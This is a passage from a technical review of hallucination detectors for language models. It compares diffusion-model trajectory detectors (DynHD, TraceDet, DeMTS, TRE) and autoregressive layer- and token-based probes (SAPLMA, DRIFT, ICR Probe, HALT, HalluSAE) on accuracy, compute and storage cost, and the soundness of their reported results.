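Whether 20 entailment calls take more compute than generating one extra answer depends on the size of the model that generates it. The entailment model has 184 million parameters, and each call covers about 200 tokens. By the $2 \times P \times n$ rule, 20 calls take roughly a tenth of the arithmetic a 70-billion-parameter model needs for an extra 100-token answer, but more than twice what a 3-billion-parameter model needs.

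### Paying for samples once

A semantic entropy probe requires sampling during training but not during use. As *ShED-HD* (2025) explains, the probe learns to predict only whether semantic entropy would be above or below a cutoff. Training does not require labels showing which answers are true. The probe is a latent-based detector because it takes hidden states as input, even though its training signal comes from an output-based detector.

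Training the probe on $M$ questions with $K$ samples each requires generating $M \times K$ extra answers, while running semantic entropy directly on $N$ answers requires $N \times K$. The probe therefore saves generation once it has checked more answers than it had training questions, whatever the value of $K$. With 2,000 training questions and ten samples each, the saving starts at the 2,001st answer.

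This also makes a large $K$ more practical, since the extra computation for more accurate training labels is needed only once. But the probe learns to reproduce semantic entropy's mistakes. If the model repeats a false answer in all ten samples, the training label is "low entropy", and the probe learns to treat that answer as safe.

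## Detectors that follow denoising steps in diffusion models

Drawing five extra answers from a diffusion model takes five more complete denoising runs. A detector can avoid those runs by using the intermediate results of the original run, which the model would otherwise discard.

### The entropy record

Most detectors for diffusion models start from the entropy of each position at each denoising step. A run with $T$ steps and $N$ positions gives a $T \times N$ table of entropies, with a row for each step and a column for each position. Each column shows how the model's uncertainty about one position changed during the run.

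*TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what intermediate steps can reveal. Asked for the capital of the United States between 1785 and 1790, a diffusion model wrote "Philadelphia" by step 8 and kept it, although the reference answer is New York. Asked which actor stars in the comedy *Life's Too Short*, a model had "Hugh Mack" at step 40, "Tom F." at step 43 and "Tom Hardy" at the end, although the actor is Warwick Davis. Both final answers are fluent and wrong, but only the answer about the actor kept changing during denoising.

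Nearly all the tests use two models, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion, running for 64 or 128 denoising steps. Both models fill a fixed number of positions, so when an answer is short, many of the positions hold padding tokens.

### How DynHD scores an answer

DynHD, the detector that Qian and colleagues propose, turns the entropy record into a score as follows:

1. Drop the positions that hold padding or other structural tokens.
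2. Reduce the remaining entropies at each step to three numbers: the mean, the maximum, and the mean of the $k$ highest.
3. Predict from the question what these numbers would be at each step if the answer were correct.
4. Pass the observed and predicted curves to a small neural network, which returns the score.

Dropping the padding matters because it can fill most of the sequence and hide the difference between answers. Suppose two answers, one hallucinated and one correct, each have six tokens in a sequence of 128 positions. At one step, the six entropies add up to 3.6 in the hallucinated answer and 0.8 in the correct one. The 122 padding positions average 0.01 and 0.03 respectively, which adds 1.2 and 3.7 and brings the totals to 4.8 and 4.5, almost the same. Without the padding, the mean entropies are 0.60 and 0.13. In Qian and colleagues' tests on LLaDA, leaving out this filter lowers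 DynHD's average AUROC by about 0.09.

The three statistics capture different kinds of uncertainty. If the hallucinated answer's entropies are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 1.8 and 1.3, the mean is 0.6, the maximum is 1.8 and the mean of the top two is 1.55. The maximum can reveal a single uncertain name in an otherwise low-entropy sentence. Over 128 steps, keeping only these statistics reduces the record from 16,384 numbers to 384.

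The predicted curve comes from a network trained only on correct answers. It takes a representation of the question and the step number, and learns the usual values of the three statistics at that step. Entropy falls faster for some questions than others, so a value that is normal for one question may be a warning sign for another.

DynHD measures the deviation between the observed statistics $a_{t,d}$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_{t,d}$ as

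$$s_{\text{path}} = \sum_{t} \omega_t \sum_{d=1}^{3} \left|a_{t,d} - \hat a_{t,d}\right|,$$

where the weights $\omega_t$ add up to 1. Take one statistic over four steps. The prediction is 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the observed values are 1.1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the deviation is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.8)/4, or 0.30. With a weight of 0.7 on the last step and 0.1 on each of the others, it is 0.60. DynHD learns its weights, and on TriviaQA they fall mostly on the final steps. A separate term adds up the squared increases in entropy, such as the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 here, because hallucinated answers often become less certain near the end.

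Training pushes these two quantities down for correct answers and above a margin for hallucinated ones. The final score comes instead from the small network, which receives the observed statistics, the predicted ones and the change to the next step. Removing either term from the training lowers average AUROC on LLaDA by only about 0.01. Qian and colleagues do not test a variant that removes only the predicted curve, so it is unclear how much DynHD gains from it.

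### TraceDet, DeMTS and TRE

TraceDet tries to select the steps that matter most. A small network takes the entropies as input and gives each step a probability of being kept, and a classifier then scores the answer from the kept steps. During training, a penalty holds the share of kept steps near a chosen level, because the network could otherwise keep them all. Qian and colleagues object that TraceDet includes the padding and that selecting only a few steps loses the overall shape of the curve.

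*DeMTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the table's structure in order to detect, for example, that some tokens have settled while related ones remain uncertain, which a mean over positions would hide. A given position has no fixed role, since the seventh token may be a surname in one answer and a preposition in another, so DeMTS learns to sort the entries into 32 or 48 groups using their entropy, content and position. It then compares the groups with each other at each step, giving later comparisons more influence, and follows each group over time.

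TRE sums each token's entropy at the step when the model reveals it, giving later steps more weight. In Weng and colleagues' tests on LLaDA with 128 steps, TRE averages 0.823 across three datasets. Weighting all steps equally lowers the average only to 0.817, but using the entropies of all tokens at every step, revealed or not, lowers it to 0.702. TRE's accuracy therefore depends much more on measuring each token's entropy when it is revealed than on weighting the steps. With an autoregressive model, a detector gets this measurement automatically.

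*TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) detects hallucinations from attention, the mechanism through which tokens in the model exchange information. It treats tokens as points in a network, links two tokens when one attends strongly to the other, and tracks how the links change across denoising steps. To save computation, it uses only four of those steps.

### Storage and arithmetic

A run with 128 steps and 128 positions produces 16,384 entropies, which take up 64 KB at four bytes each. Storing an embedding of 4,096 two-byte numbers for every entry instead takes about 134 MB. Generating 64 answers at once would need 4 MB for entropies or 8.6 GB for embeddings. Chang and colleagues chose entropies for TraceDet partly because embeddings made the record extremely large and often caused numerical problems.

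It is unclear whether DeMTS needs the larger amount. Its equations use an embedding from the model for every position at every step, but Zhang and colleagues' implementation notes list only entropies and token IDs. If DeMTS looks up the embeddings from the IDs afterwards, it needs only about another 64 KB of storage per answer. Alternatively, it could reduce each embedding to its working size of 64 numbers as soon as the model produces it, which would take 2 MB. TDGNet limits storage by reading few steps. The hidden states from four steps take about 4 MB.

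Computing entropies adds very little arithmetic to denoising. As a rule of thumb, a model with $P$ parameters takes $2 \times P \times n$ operations to process $n$ positions, so an 8-billion-parameter model that processes 128 positions 128 times takes about 260 trillion operations. Each entropy takes roughly five operations per vocabulary entry. LLaDA's vocabulary has about 126,000 tokens, so all 16,384 entropies take about 10 billion operations, or 0.004% of the total.

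| Work for one answer | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Denoising | 260,000 billion |
| Computing all the entropies | 10 billion |
| Reducing full embeddings to 64 numbers (DeMTS) | 9 billion |
| Grouping and attention (DeMTS) | 0.15 billion |
| Statistics and scoring network (DynHD) | 0.001 billion |

The last row assumes $k = 10$ and a network with 64 hidden units. Qian and colleagues give the complexity of the filtering and statistics as $O(T \cdot l \log k)$, where $l$ is the number of positions. The scoring network adds $O(T(dh + h^2))$, where $d$ is 3 and $h$ is the number of hidden units. Their analysis takes the entropies as given, so it leaves out the work of computing them, which is the largest part of DynHD's arithmetic. Including this step does not change their conclusion that the detector's arithmetic is negligible next to the model's.

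Zhang and colleagues give the cost of DeMTS as

$$O(TNKd + TK^2d + KT^2d),$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $d$ is the size of each representation. With $K = 32$ and $d = 64$, the three terms come to 34, 8 and 34 million multiplications. Comparing all 128 positions directly would take 268 million, so grouping them saves nearly three quarters of that work. But the formula excludes the transformations that DeMTS applies to each token. If the embeddings have 4,096 numbers, reducing them to 64 takes about 4.3 billion multiplications, far more than the grouping saves. Even so, this is a very small addition to denoising.

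### Costs that the operation count leaves out

Like TRE, the other entropy-based detectors need the model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) at every step. They therefore cannot be used with a service that returns only finished text.

At two bytes each, the logits for 128 positions take up about 32 MB of memory per step. Reading them once adds about 0.2% to the memory traffic for the model's weights, which is small but about 50 times the entropies' share of the arithmetic. Saving the logits from every step would take about 4.1 GB per answer, so an efficient implementation computes the entropies on the GPU at each step and then discards the logits.

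DynHD, TraceDet and DeMTS also need labelled answers. For each dataset, Qian and colleagues used 1,400 answers for training, 300 for choosing the best version and 300 for testing. Zhang and colleagues used 1,600, 200 and 200. Recording 1,700 runs of 128 steps for DynHD takes 217,600 forward passes, which adds only 0.17% to the denoising done by a service that goes on to check a million answers. The labels may be harder to obtain than the recordings, especially in a field where an automatic judge is unreliable. TRE needs neither labels nor training.

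### Reported accuracy

The main comparisons use TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. This table averages the published AUROCs over the three datasets, each with 64 and 128 steps:

| Detector | Denoising runs per answer checked | Needs labels | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity (best output-based) | several | no | 0.601 | 0.665 |
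| EigenScore (best latent-based) | several | no | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| TraceDet | one | yes | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| TRE | one | no | 0.827 | 0.811 |
| DynHD | one | yes | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| DeMTS | one | yes | 0.873 | 0.874 |

On these figures, all four trajectory-based detectors are more accurate than the older methods and need only the original denoising run. EigenScore, the best latent-based method, compares the hidden states of several answers. TSV is the best of those that use a single run, scoring 0.590 on LLaDA and 0.652 on Dream.

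How a detector uses the recorded run greatly affects its score. Chang and colleagues also tried a plain average of the entropies, which scores about 0.63 on LLaDA, no better than EigenScore. Even a simple change, such as DynHD's padding filter, can help. Without the filter, DynHD averages about 0.755 on LLaDA, which would reduce its lead over TraceDet from 0.122 to about 0.035. On Dream, its lead is only 0.035 even with the filter.

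DeMTS beats DynHD by an average of 0.031 AUROC on each of the two models. An AUROC of 0.87 measured on 200 answers, half of them hallucinated, has a standard error of about 0.026 per dataset. If the results for 64 and 128 steps share the same questions, the average lead on one model is then about one and a half standard errors. DeMTS scores higher in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and step count, which makes a real advantage more likely, though those results are not independent.

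### Plots of accuracy against time

DynHD appears in the upper left of Qian and colleagues' plot of AUROC against inference time. They describe it as about as fast as CCS, which reads hidden states from a single run, and much faster than methods that sample several answers. Since DynHD is also the most accurate detector they test, it beats every slower one on both measures. If CCS is slightly faster, it is also on the Pareto frontier, even though its average AUROC on LLaDA is only 0.556.

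In Zhang and colleagues' plot, DeMTS has both the highest AUROC and the shortest time, so choosing among the plotted methods on those two measures alone involves no trade-off.

However, TRE is not among the baselines that Zhang and colleagues list. Weng and colleagues timed TRE on 100 TriviaQA questions and found it faster than the methods they compared it with, but they did not include DynHD or DeMTS. TRE needs only a weighted sum of some of the entropies, so it should be at least as fast as DeMTS on the same hardware. If it is faster, both are on the frontier, since DeMTS has the higher AUROC. TRE also stays on the frontier if the number of labels is a third axis, because no other detector in the table matches its accuracy without labels.

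Neither Qian and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues define "inference time" when they discuss their plots. If it includes several seconds of denoising, normal variation could hide a difference of a few milliseconds between two single-run detectors. The difference between one denoising run and several is large enough to matter either way. Weng and colleagues exclude training time from their comparison, which favours the trained detectors.

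The operation counts also make it uncertain which single-run detector is fastest. Zhang and colleagues report that DeMTS is, but under the assumptions above it does over 100 times as much arithmetic as DynHD once the entropies are available. Arithmetic on this small scale often takes less time than starting the program's separate GPU operations, so the ranking may depend mainly on how each detector was written. Each group also timed its own method on different hardware (RTX 3090 GPUs for DynHD, L40s for DeMTS and a Quadro RTX 6000 for TRE), so times from the three papers are not directly comparable.

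### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The trained detectors are less accurate on kinds of questions they have not seen. Qian and colleagues trained DynHD on each of the three datasets and tested it on the other two. Zhang and colleagues did the same with DeMTS:

| Detector | Trained and tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | 0.720 (LLaDA), 0.808 (Dream) | 0.663 |
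| DynHD | 0.842 (LLaDA), 0.843 (Dream) | 0.729 |
| DeMTS | 0.873 (LLaDA), 0.874 (Dream) | 0.735 |

DeMTS's lead over DynHD shrinks from 0.031 to 0.006. Scores also vary widely around the averages, depending on the pair of datasets. DynHD trained on TriviaQA scores 0.854 on HotpotQA, about as well as when it is trained on HotpotQA itself, but only 0.686 on CommonsenseQA. Qian and colleagues suggest that fixed answer options make the model converge on an answer faster, which leaves less uncertainty to observe.

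For a service with no labelled answers from its own field, TRE may therefore be the best choice of the four. Its averages of 0.827 and 0.811 are higher than what DynHD or DeMTS achieves on unfamiliar questions. The comparison favours TRE somewhat, because Weng and colleagues chose its formula after studying entropy curves from the same models and datasets they later used to test it. TRE has no parameters to fit, but its accuracy could still fall on a new kind of question.

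### Matching baselines from different tests

The papers on TraceDet, DynHD, TRE and DeMTS report identical AUROCs, to three decimal places, for all seven older detectors. This is surprising because their tests differ. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers for DynHD and TRE. For DeMTS, Qwen3-8B labelled the answers to TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and a rule labelled those to CommonsenseQA by matching the chosen option. The test sets had 300 answers per dataset for DynHD, 200 for DeMTS and up to 800 for TRE.

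The later papers probably took the baseline figures from TraceDet, since new tests on different answers and labels would almost never give the same figures throughout. Weng and colleagues state that they ran all applicable methods on the same saved answers, which fits the matching figures only if they reused TraceDet's answers and labels. The DynHD results in the DeMTS paper are also within 0.002 of the original results in all twelve combinations, a much closer match than a new test on 200 answers would normally give.

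The rows of the accuracy table may therefore describe different sets of answers, so part of the difference between two detectors could come from the answers they were tested on. Such differences can be large. Hemmat and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.64 for semantic entropy on CommonsenseQA with LLaDA, while Chang and colleagues report 0.44. For TSV on TriviaQA with Dream, Hemmat and colleagues report 0.50, while the TraceDet paper reports about 0.75. These gaps are larger than DynHD's lead over TraceDet, even though three of the researchers worked on both papers.

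TDGNet averages 0.68 on LLaDA and 0.73 on Dream, across the same three datasets and a set of mathematics problems. Both averages are below TraceDet's, but the set-ups differ too much to show which detector is better. A fair comparison would test all five detectors on the same saved runs with the same labels.

### A test by a separate group

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) tested a simpler trajectory-based detector on the same two models. The detector computes a score using logistic regression on 21 features, which describe when the diffusion model commits to each token of the answer and how its confidence changes around that moment.

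They report results separately for two kinds of error, which they identify by generating three answers to each question. An error counts as repeated if most of the answers give the same wrong reply, and as varied otherwise. For example, LLaDA made a repeated error when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, answering "baseball" all three times although the reference answer is football.

| Model and dataset | Repeated errors | Varied errors |
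|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 0.631 | 0.737 |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 0.598 | 0.721 |
| LLaDA, PopQA | 0.794 | 0.886 |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 0.602 | 0.637 |
| Dream, HotpotQA | 0.626 | 0.699 |
| Dream, PopQA | 0.645 | 0.808 |

The detector is better than chance at finding repeated errors, whereas disagreement between the three answers has an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55 on such errors across the four models in the study. Following a single denoising run can therefore catch some errors that extra samples would miss, without the computation needed to generate those samples.

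The scores are much lower than those for DynHD, TRE and DeMTS. Weighting the two kinds of error by their frequency gives about 0.65 for LLaDA on TriviaQA and 0.64 on HotpotQA. DynHD's reported scores with the same number of steps are 0.866 and 0.843. The simpler features and classifier could explain part of the gap. The labels also differ. Darshan and colleagues count a question as correct if any of its three answers contains the reference answer, so some runs they treat as correct may have ended in a wrong answer. Their results show that recording the denoising steps is not enough to reach an AUROC of 0.85, although the study was not a replication of DynHD.

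They also found that LLaDA's average confidence during denoising is almost useless, with AUROCs of about 0.50 on all three datasets. Weng and colleagues similarly found that averaging over all tokens loses much of the signal, although average entropy still did better than chance in their test.

A detector that follows denoising could save computation by stopping a bad answer early. Darshan and colleagues built a larger detector that gives warnings during the run. With a false positive rate of at most 30%, it catches 66% of LLaDA's hallucinations on TriviaQA, and half of its detections come by step 28 of 128. Stopping a single run there would save 100 forward passes. But this detector compares three runs, which together have used 84 passes by step 28, and it may stop up to 30% of correct answers. It also uses features of the question. Those features and the comparison between runs may account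 for many of the early warnings, since Weng and colleagues found that the entropies of hallucinated and correct answers differ mainly near the end of denoising.

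## Detectors that follow layers and tokens in autoregressive models

A detector can follow how an autoregressive model's hidden state changes from layer to layer within a forward pass, and how signals such as log-probabilities change from token to token. The model produces these values anyway, so the detector only adds the work of capturing and processing them. There are no denoising steps to follow, because an autoregressive model writes each token once.

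### SAPLMA and DRIFT

SAPLMA is a useful baseline because it ignores changes across both layers and tokens. The version in *PARALLAX* uses only the answer's last token at one layer. For Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, its input is the 8,192 numbers at layer 56 of 80.

DRIFT, the detector that *PARALLAX* proposes, compares several layers. (Bhatnagar and colleagues used the same name for a different paper in January 2026.) It works as follows:

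1. Take the hidden states of the answer's tokens at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth. In Llama 3.3 70B these are layers 48, 56, 64 and 68.
2. Average each layer's states over the tokens, which leaves four vectors.
3. For each of the six pairs of layers $a$ and $b$, compute the difference between the two vectors, the cosine of the angle between them, and the length of the difference:

$$\phi_{ab} = \left[\,h^{(b)} - h^{(a)},\ \cos\left(h^{(a)}, h^{(b)}\right),\ \left\|h^{(b)} - h^{(a)}\right\|\,\right].$$

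4. Join the six results, rescale them, and fit a logistic regression.

If the hidden states had only two numbers, say (3, 4) at one layer and (4, 3) at the next, the difference would be (1, −1), its length 1.41, and the cosine between the two states 0.96. In Llama 3.3 70B, each pair of layers gives 8,192 differences, one cosine and one length, so the six pairs give 49,164 features.

Most of these features are redundant. The change from layer 48 to layer 68 is the sum of the changes from 48 to 56, 56 to 64 and 64 to 68, so three of the six differences determine the other three. A logistic regression on the four concatenated hidden states could also reproduce the effect of every difference, because it computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Only the six cosines and six lengths can't be computed as weighted sums of the hidden states. The differences also lose information, since adding the same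 vector to all four layers would leave them unchanged.

DRIFT-concat tests whether the differences help. It joins the averaged hidden states and leaves out the differences, cosines and lengths. According to the paper's text, it uses only three of DRIFT's four layers, but its memory use is almost exactly four times SAPLMA's, which suggests that the version tested used all four.

### DRIFT against SAPLMA

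The times and memory below are for Llama 3.3 70B, and the AUROCs are averages over twelve models:

| Detector | Time per prompt (ms) | Memory (MB) | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 111 | 635 | 0.706 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT-concat | 541 | 2,539 | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| DRIFT | 1,191 | 4,243 | 0.669 | 0.879 |

DRIFT takes nearly eleven times as long as SAPLMA and is no more accurate on average. (A figure caption in *PARALLAX* gives the ratio as six, but that is the ratio of feature counts.) On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA beats DRIFT on eleven of the twelve models, and DRIFT-concat beats DRIFT on all twelve. On HaluBench, DRIFT-concat beats DRIFT on eight models, loses on three and ties on one. The differences between layers therefore seem to add no information beyond the hidden states. *PARALLAX* itself proposes DRIFT, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain DRIFT's poor results.

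The choice of token may matter more than the number of layers. In a test on Llama 3.3 70B and TruthfulQA, a probe on the averaged hidden state from layer 56 has an AUROC of 0.709. DRIFT, which uses four layers, raises this to 0.729, but SAPLMA reaches 0.751 with only layer 56 by using the last token instead of the average.

The times in the table seem too long for checking one more answer. Scoring 49,164 features with a logistic regression takes about 49,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in far less than a millisecond. One answer's features also take up only about 0.2 MB, compared with the 4,243 MB reported. Both figures would make more sense if they covered loading the whole dataset and fitting the regression to it, with the time then divided by the 1,634 prompts. Li and colleagues measured only 0.76 ms per answer for SAPLMA's scoring, though on a smaller model.

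The paper's timings for obtaining the hidden states have a similar problem. It reports 15.6 seconds for loading and 9.6 ms per prompt for extraction, but 15.6 seconds divided by 1,634 prompts is also about 9.6 ms. Both figures probably describe the same load from disk, in which case neither includes running the 70B model. In a service, the time difference between DRIFT and SAPLMA could be much smaller than a second, though SAPLMA would still require less computation.

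### ICR Probe

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, follow every layer instead of four. Each layer updates a token's hidden state in two ways. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network adds information stored in the model's weights. The detector estimates which of the two dominates each update:

1. Subtract the token's hidden state before the layer from its state after the layer.
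2. Measure how far this update points towards the hidden state of each token in the context, and turn the results into shares that add up to 1.
3. Average the attention scores over the layer's attention heads, which are units that each compute their own scores, and turn these into shares as well.
4. Compare the two sets of shares on the 20 tokens with the highest attention, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

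For example, attention might give three tokens shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the update's shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.007 with natural logarithms, which suggests that attention drove the update. If the update's shares are instead 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.28, which suggests that the feed-forward network drove it. The detector averages these scores over the answer's tokens to get one number per layer, then passes the averages to a classifier with about 16,000 parameters.

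Zhang and colleagues present ICR Probe's small classifier as an advantage over SAPLMA, whose classifier has 110,000 parameters by their count. But classifier size is a poor measure of ICR Probe's total computation, since nearly all of that computation goes into producing the 32 or so numbers that the classifier takes as input.

Across three models and four datasets, ICR Probe averages 0.788 and SAPLMA 0.763. ICR Probe scores higher in all twelve combinations except TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 7B and TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B. Each test set has about 2,000 answers, so the average difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

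Following all the layers doesn't always add much. For Qwen2.5 7B on HaluEval, the divergence at layer 11 alone has an AUROC of 0.769 without any trained classifier, compared with 0.800 for the full probe. The single-layer figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from choosing the best layer after seeing the results. On Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues also removed a third of the layers at a time. Removing the early layers lowered the average AUROC from 0.825 to 0.797, and removing the middle ones lowered it to 0.749.

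### HD-NDEs

*HD-NDEs* (2025) tracks the last layer's hidden state from token to token. The method is meant for answers with an early error, which may leave little trace in the last token's state. It compresses each token's hidden state to 1,024 numbers. A neural network then learns a differential equation that describes how a running summary of the answer should change, and a classifier scores the result.

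The paper tests three kinds of equation. An ordinary differential equation fixes the whole path from its starting point. A controlled one lets each new token influence the path, and a stochastic one adds random noise. In its simplest numerical form, the controlled version updates the summary $z$ by

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + f(z_t)\,(y_{t+1} - y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the compressed state of token $t$ and $f$ is the trained network. If two neighbouring tokens have the same state, the summary doesn't change.

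The main test uses short statements that GPT-4o rewrote to reverse their meaning with few changes, for example by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Averaged over six models and four sets of statements, the controlled version has an AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.618 for SAPLMA. On four question-answering datasets, its lead over SAPLMA shrinks to about 0.03.

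Training takes about twice as long as for SAPLMA. The paper gives no inference times, but scoring should also be slower because the steps have to run in order. The more accurate solver in the paper evaluates the network four times per token, so a 100-token answer needs 400 evaluations. Each involves little arithmetic, but a GPU can't run them in parallel.

### HALT

HALT follows the probabilities from token to token and needs no hidden states. It reads 20 log-probabilities for each token and adds five summary features, such as the entropy of the alternatives to the chosen token and the change in certainty since the previous token. A recurrent network with 5 million parameters processes the sequence in both directions. The detector then averages the network's output over the 15% of positions where it is largest, because an error may affect only a few tokens.

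Shapiro and colleagues tested whether token order matters by training classifiers on summary statistics for the whole answer. They compared detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hallucinated and correct classes. F1 combines precision and true positive rate. The best of these classifiers scored 0.430, and HALT scored 0.670.

This gap probably exaggerates the value of following the tokens. Random guessing in the right proportions would score 0.507, so the summary classifiers did worse than guessing, possibly because their thresholds were badly chosen. On RAGTruth, HALT's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is 0.707, compared with 0.663 for the best single summary, the average entropy of the alternatives. HALT also benefits from training on labelled RAGTruth answers, while the entropy score needs no training.

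HALT can work with less information, but it becomes less accurate. Its macro-F1 falls from 0.670 to 0.635 with five log-probabilities, and to 0.593 with only the chosen token's log-probability. A version that reads the tokens only from left to right has a macro-F1 of 0.600, but it could score an answer while the model is still writing it, whereas the full version has to wait for the last token.

HALT's results against detectors that need more computation are mixed. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, HALT has an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.65 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that Shapiro and colleagues describe as using 20 extra answers. SelfCheckGPT scores higher on CoQA (0.91 to 0.65) and on the summarisation set XSum (0.68 to 0.59). The SelfCheckGPT figures come from another paper, so the set-ups may differ.

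HALT also needs training, which took 10 to 25 minutes on one GPU with about 60,000 labelled answers. The score of a detector trained on Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drops from 0.670 to 0.540 when it is applied to Qwen2.5 7B's, so each model needs its own detector. The labels can be reused, however, because the probabilities came from running existing answers through each model. Most of the results therefore test how well HALT detects hallucinations in text that the model did not write.

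### Where the added cost comes from

The overhead comes from reading the activations, storing them, building features and scoring. Reading takes little work during generation, since the hidden states are already on the GPU and the detector only has to copy them. If only the finished text is available, the model has to process both the prompt and the answer again. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, that takes about 17.6 trillion operations, probably far more than the other steps need in any detector described above.

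The table estimates the remaining work for the same answer on Llama 3.1 8B, assuming the detector captures its inputs during generation and stores two bytes per number. Generating the answer's 100 tokens takes about 1,600 billion operations.

| Detector | What it stores | Storage | Operations for features and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 20 log-probabilities per answer token | 4 KB | 1 billion |
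| SAPLMA | One hidden state | 8 KB | Under 0.001 billion |
| DRIFT | Four running totals | 33 KB | 0.002 billion |
| HD-NDEs | One hidden state per answer token | 0.8 MB | 0.8 billion, plus the solver |
| ICR Probe | Hidden states of all tokens at every layer, plus attention scores | About 290 MB, plus attention scores | 29 billion |

SAPLMA's cost grows only with the width of the model, the number of values in each hidden state. DRIFT's cost also grows with the length of the answer and the number of layers. The number of layer pairs it uses rises roughly with the square of the number of layers, so using all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B would give 3,160 pairs and about 26 million features. HALT's cost grows with the length of the answer but not with the size of the model.

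The computation ICR Probe requires grows with the number of layers, the model's width, and the product of the answer's length and the total length of the text. In this example, computing its features adds less than 2% to the arithmetic needed to generate the answer. With a 10,000-token prompt, it would add about 17%, and ICR Probe would also have to store about 2.6 GB of hidden states unless it processed each layer as the model reached it.

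### Attention scores and fast attention code

ICR Probe can slow down the model itself because it needs attention scores. Attention computes a score between each token and every token before it, turns the scores into weights, and averages those tokens' information using the weights. A simple implementation writes the full table of scores to GPU memory. For 1,100 tokens, 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, the tables contain about 1.2 billion scores and take up 2.5 GB. Ten times as many tokens would make them a hundred times as large.

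Fast attention code, such as FlashAttention, avoids writing these tables. It processes the scores in small blocks, keeps running totals, and discards each block after use. This produces the same average, but the complete scores are never in memory for a detector to read. An operator therefore has to use slower code or compute the required scores again. Recomputing only the rows for the answer's 100 tokens would take much less work than rebuilding the whole table, but the operator would have to add this step to the serving software.

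The attention scores improve ICR Probe's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with equal scores for every token on Gemma 2 9B, the average AUROC fell from 0.825 to 0.783, close to SAPLMA's average of 0.781 on the same model and datasets. ICR Probe's lead over SAPLMA on this model therefore seems to depend on the attention scores, which are the hardest input to obtain.

In OpenHalDet's cost runs, ICR Probe takes 13.0 seconds per 100 examples, compared with 4.6 seconds for SAPLMA, and has a lower AUROC. The times are a useful indication of ICR Probe's extra computation, but the AUROC comparison is based on very little data.

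### HalluSAE's cost estimates

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the hidden states' path through the layers mainly to choose which layers to take features from. They pass Gemma 2 9B's hidden states through sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each hidden state using a few active features out of 131,072. At each layer, they measure how far hallucinated and factual answers lie from the average factual answer. The gap between the two groups grows sharply from layer 23 to layer 35, so they choose 100 features from those layers and train a logistic regression on them. The resulting detector doesn't track how the features change from one layer to the next.

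They estimate the relative cost of several detectors as follows, where 1 appears to mean running the model without a detector:

| Detector | Relative cost | AUROC on HaluEval | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 1.3 | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| HaloScope | 2.1 | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| HalluSAE | 2.3 | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 6.5 | 0.638 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 10.8 | 0.628 | 0.719 |

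The trained detectors learned from HaluEval answers, so TriviaQA tests how well they work on unfamiliar questions. On TriviaQA, HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope falls from 0.085 to 0.015.

Most of HalluSAE's extra computation looks avoidable. Computing all 131,072 features for one token takes about 0.9 billion operations at one layer and about 12 billion across 13 layers, compared with roughly 18 billion for the model's own work on that token. Using all 42 layers would take about three times as many extra operations as using 13. But the finished detector needs only 100 features, and this type of autoencoder computes each feature separately. Computing only those 100 would take less than a million operations per token, so running the model with the detector could take little more computation than running it alone.

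Limiting the number of layers doesn't reduce accuracy in the tests. A version that covers all 42 layers with 420 features has an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluEval and 0.79 on TriviaQA, slightly below the main version's 0.93 and 0.80. SAPLMA's relative computational cost of 1.3 is surprisingly high for a classifier that reads one hidden state. The cause may be the time the software needs to capture the state, or the way the researchers ran the model.

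### Why the results disagree

DRIFT does no better than SAPLMA, while ICR Probe and HD-NDEs both outperform SAPLMA in their own papers. This may be partly because ICR Probe and HD-NDEs add information that SAPLMA doesn't use. ICR Probe adds attention scores, and HD-NDEs adds the states of all the earlier tokens. DRIFT instead adds differences that its logistic regression could already compute from the hidden states. The new information could explain the gains of ICR Probe and HD-NDEs even if the order of the layers or tokens mattered little.

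The test statements probably explain much of HD-NDEs' large lead. Two statements that differ by one word in the middle can end in the same words, and *HD-NDEs* gives an example in which the last tokens' states are nearly identical. For the question-answering sets, the researchers chose pairs of answers with very different wording. They attribute the smaller lead on those sets to this choice, which made the last token's state more informative.

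The rewritten statements may also contain a clue to the label. If GPT-4o often made true statements false by adding "not" or "doesn't", a detector that reads every token could learn to detect those words. The paper doesn't control for this, and training on three sets of statements and testing on the fourth doesn't rule it out, because the same clue could appear in all four. The controlled version had an AUROC of 0.801 in that test, compared with SAPLMA's 0.654, but this is not clear evidence that the controlled version recognises false statements in general.

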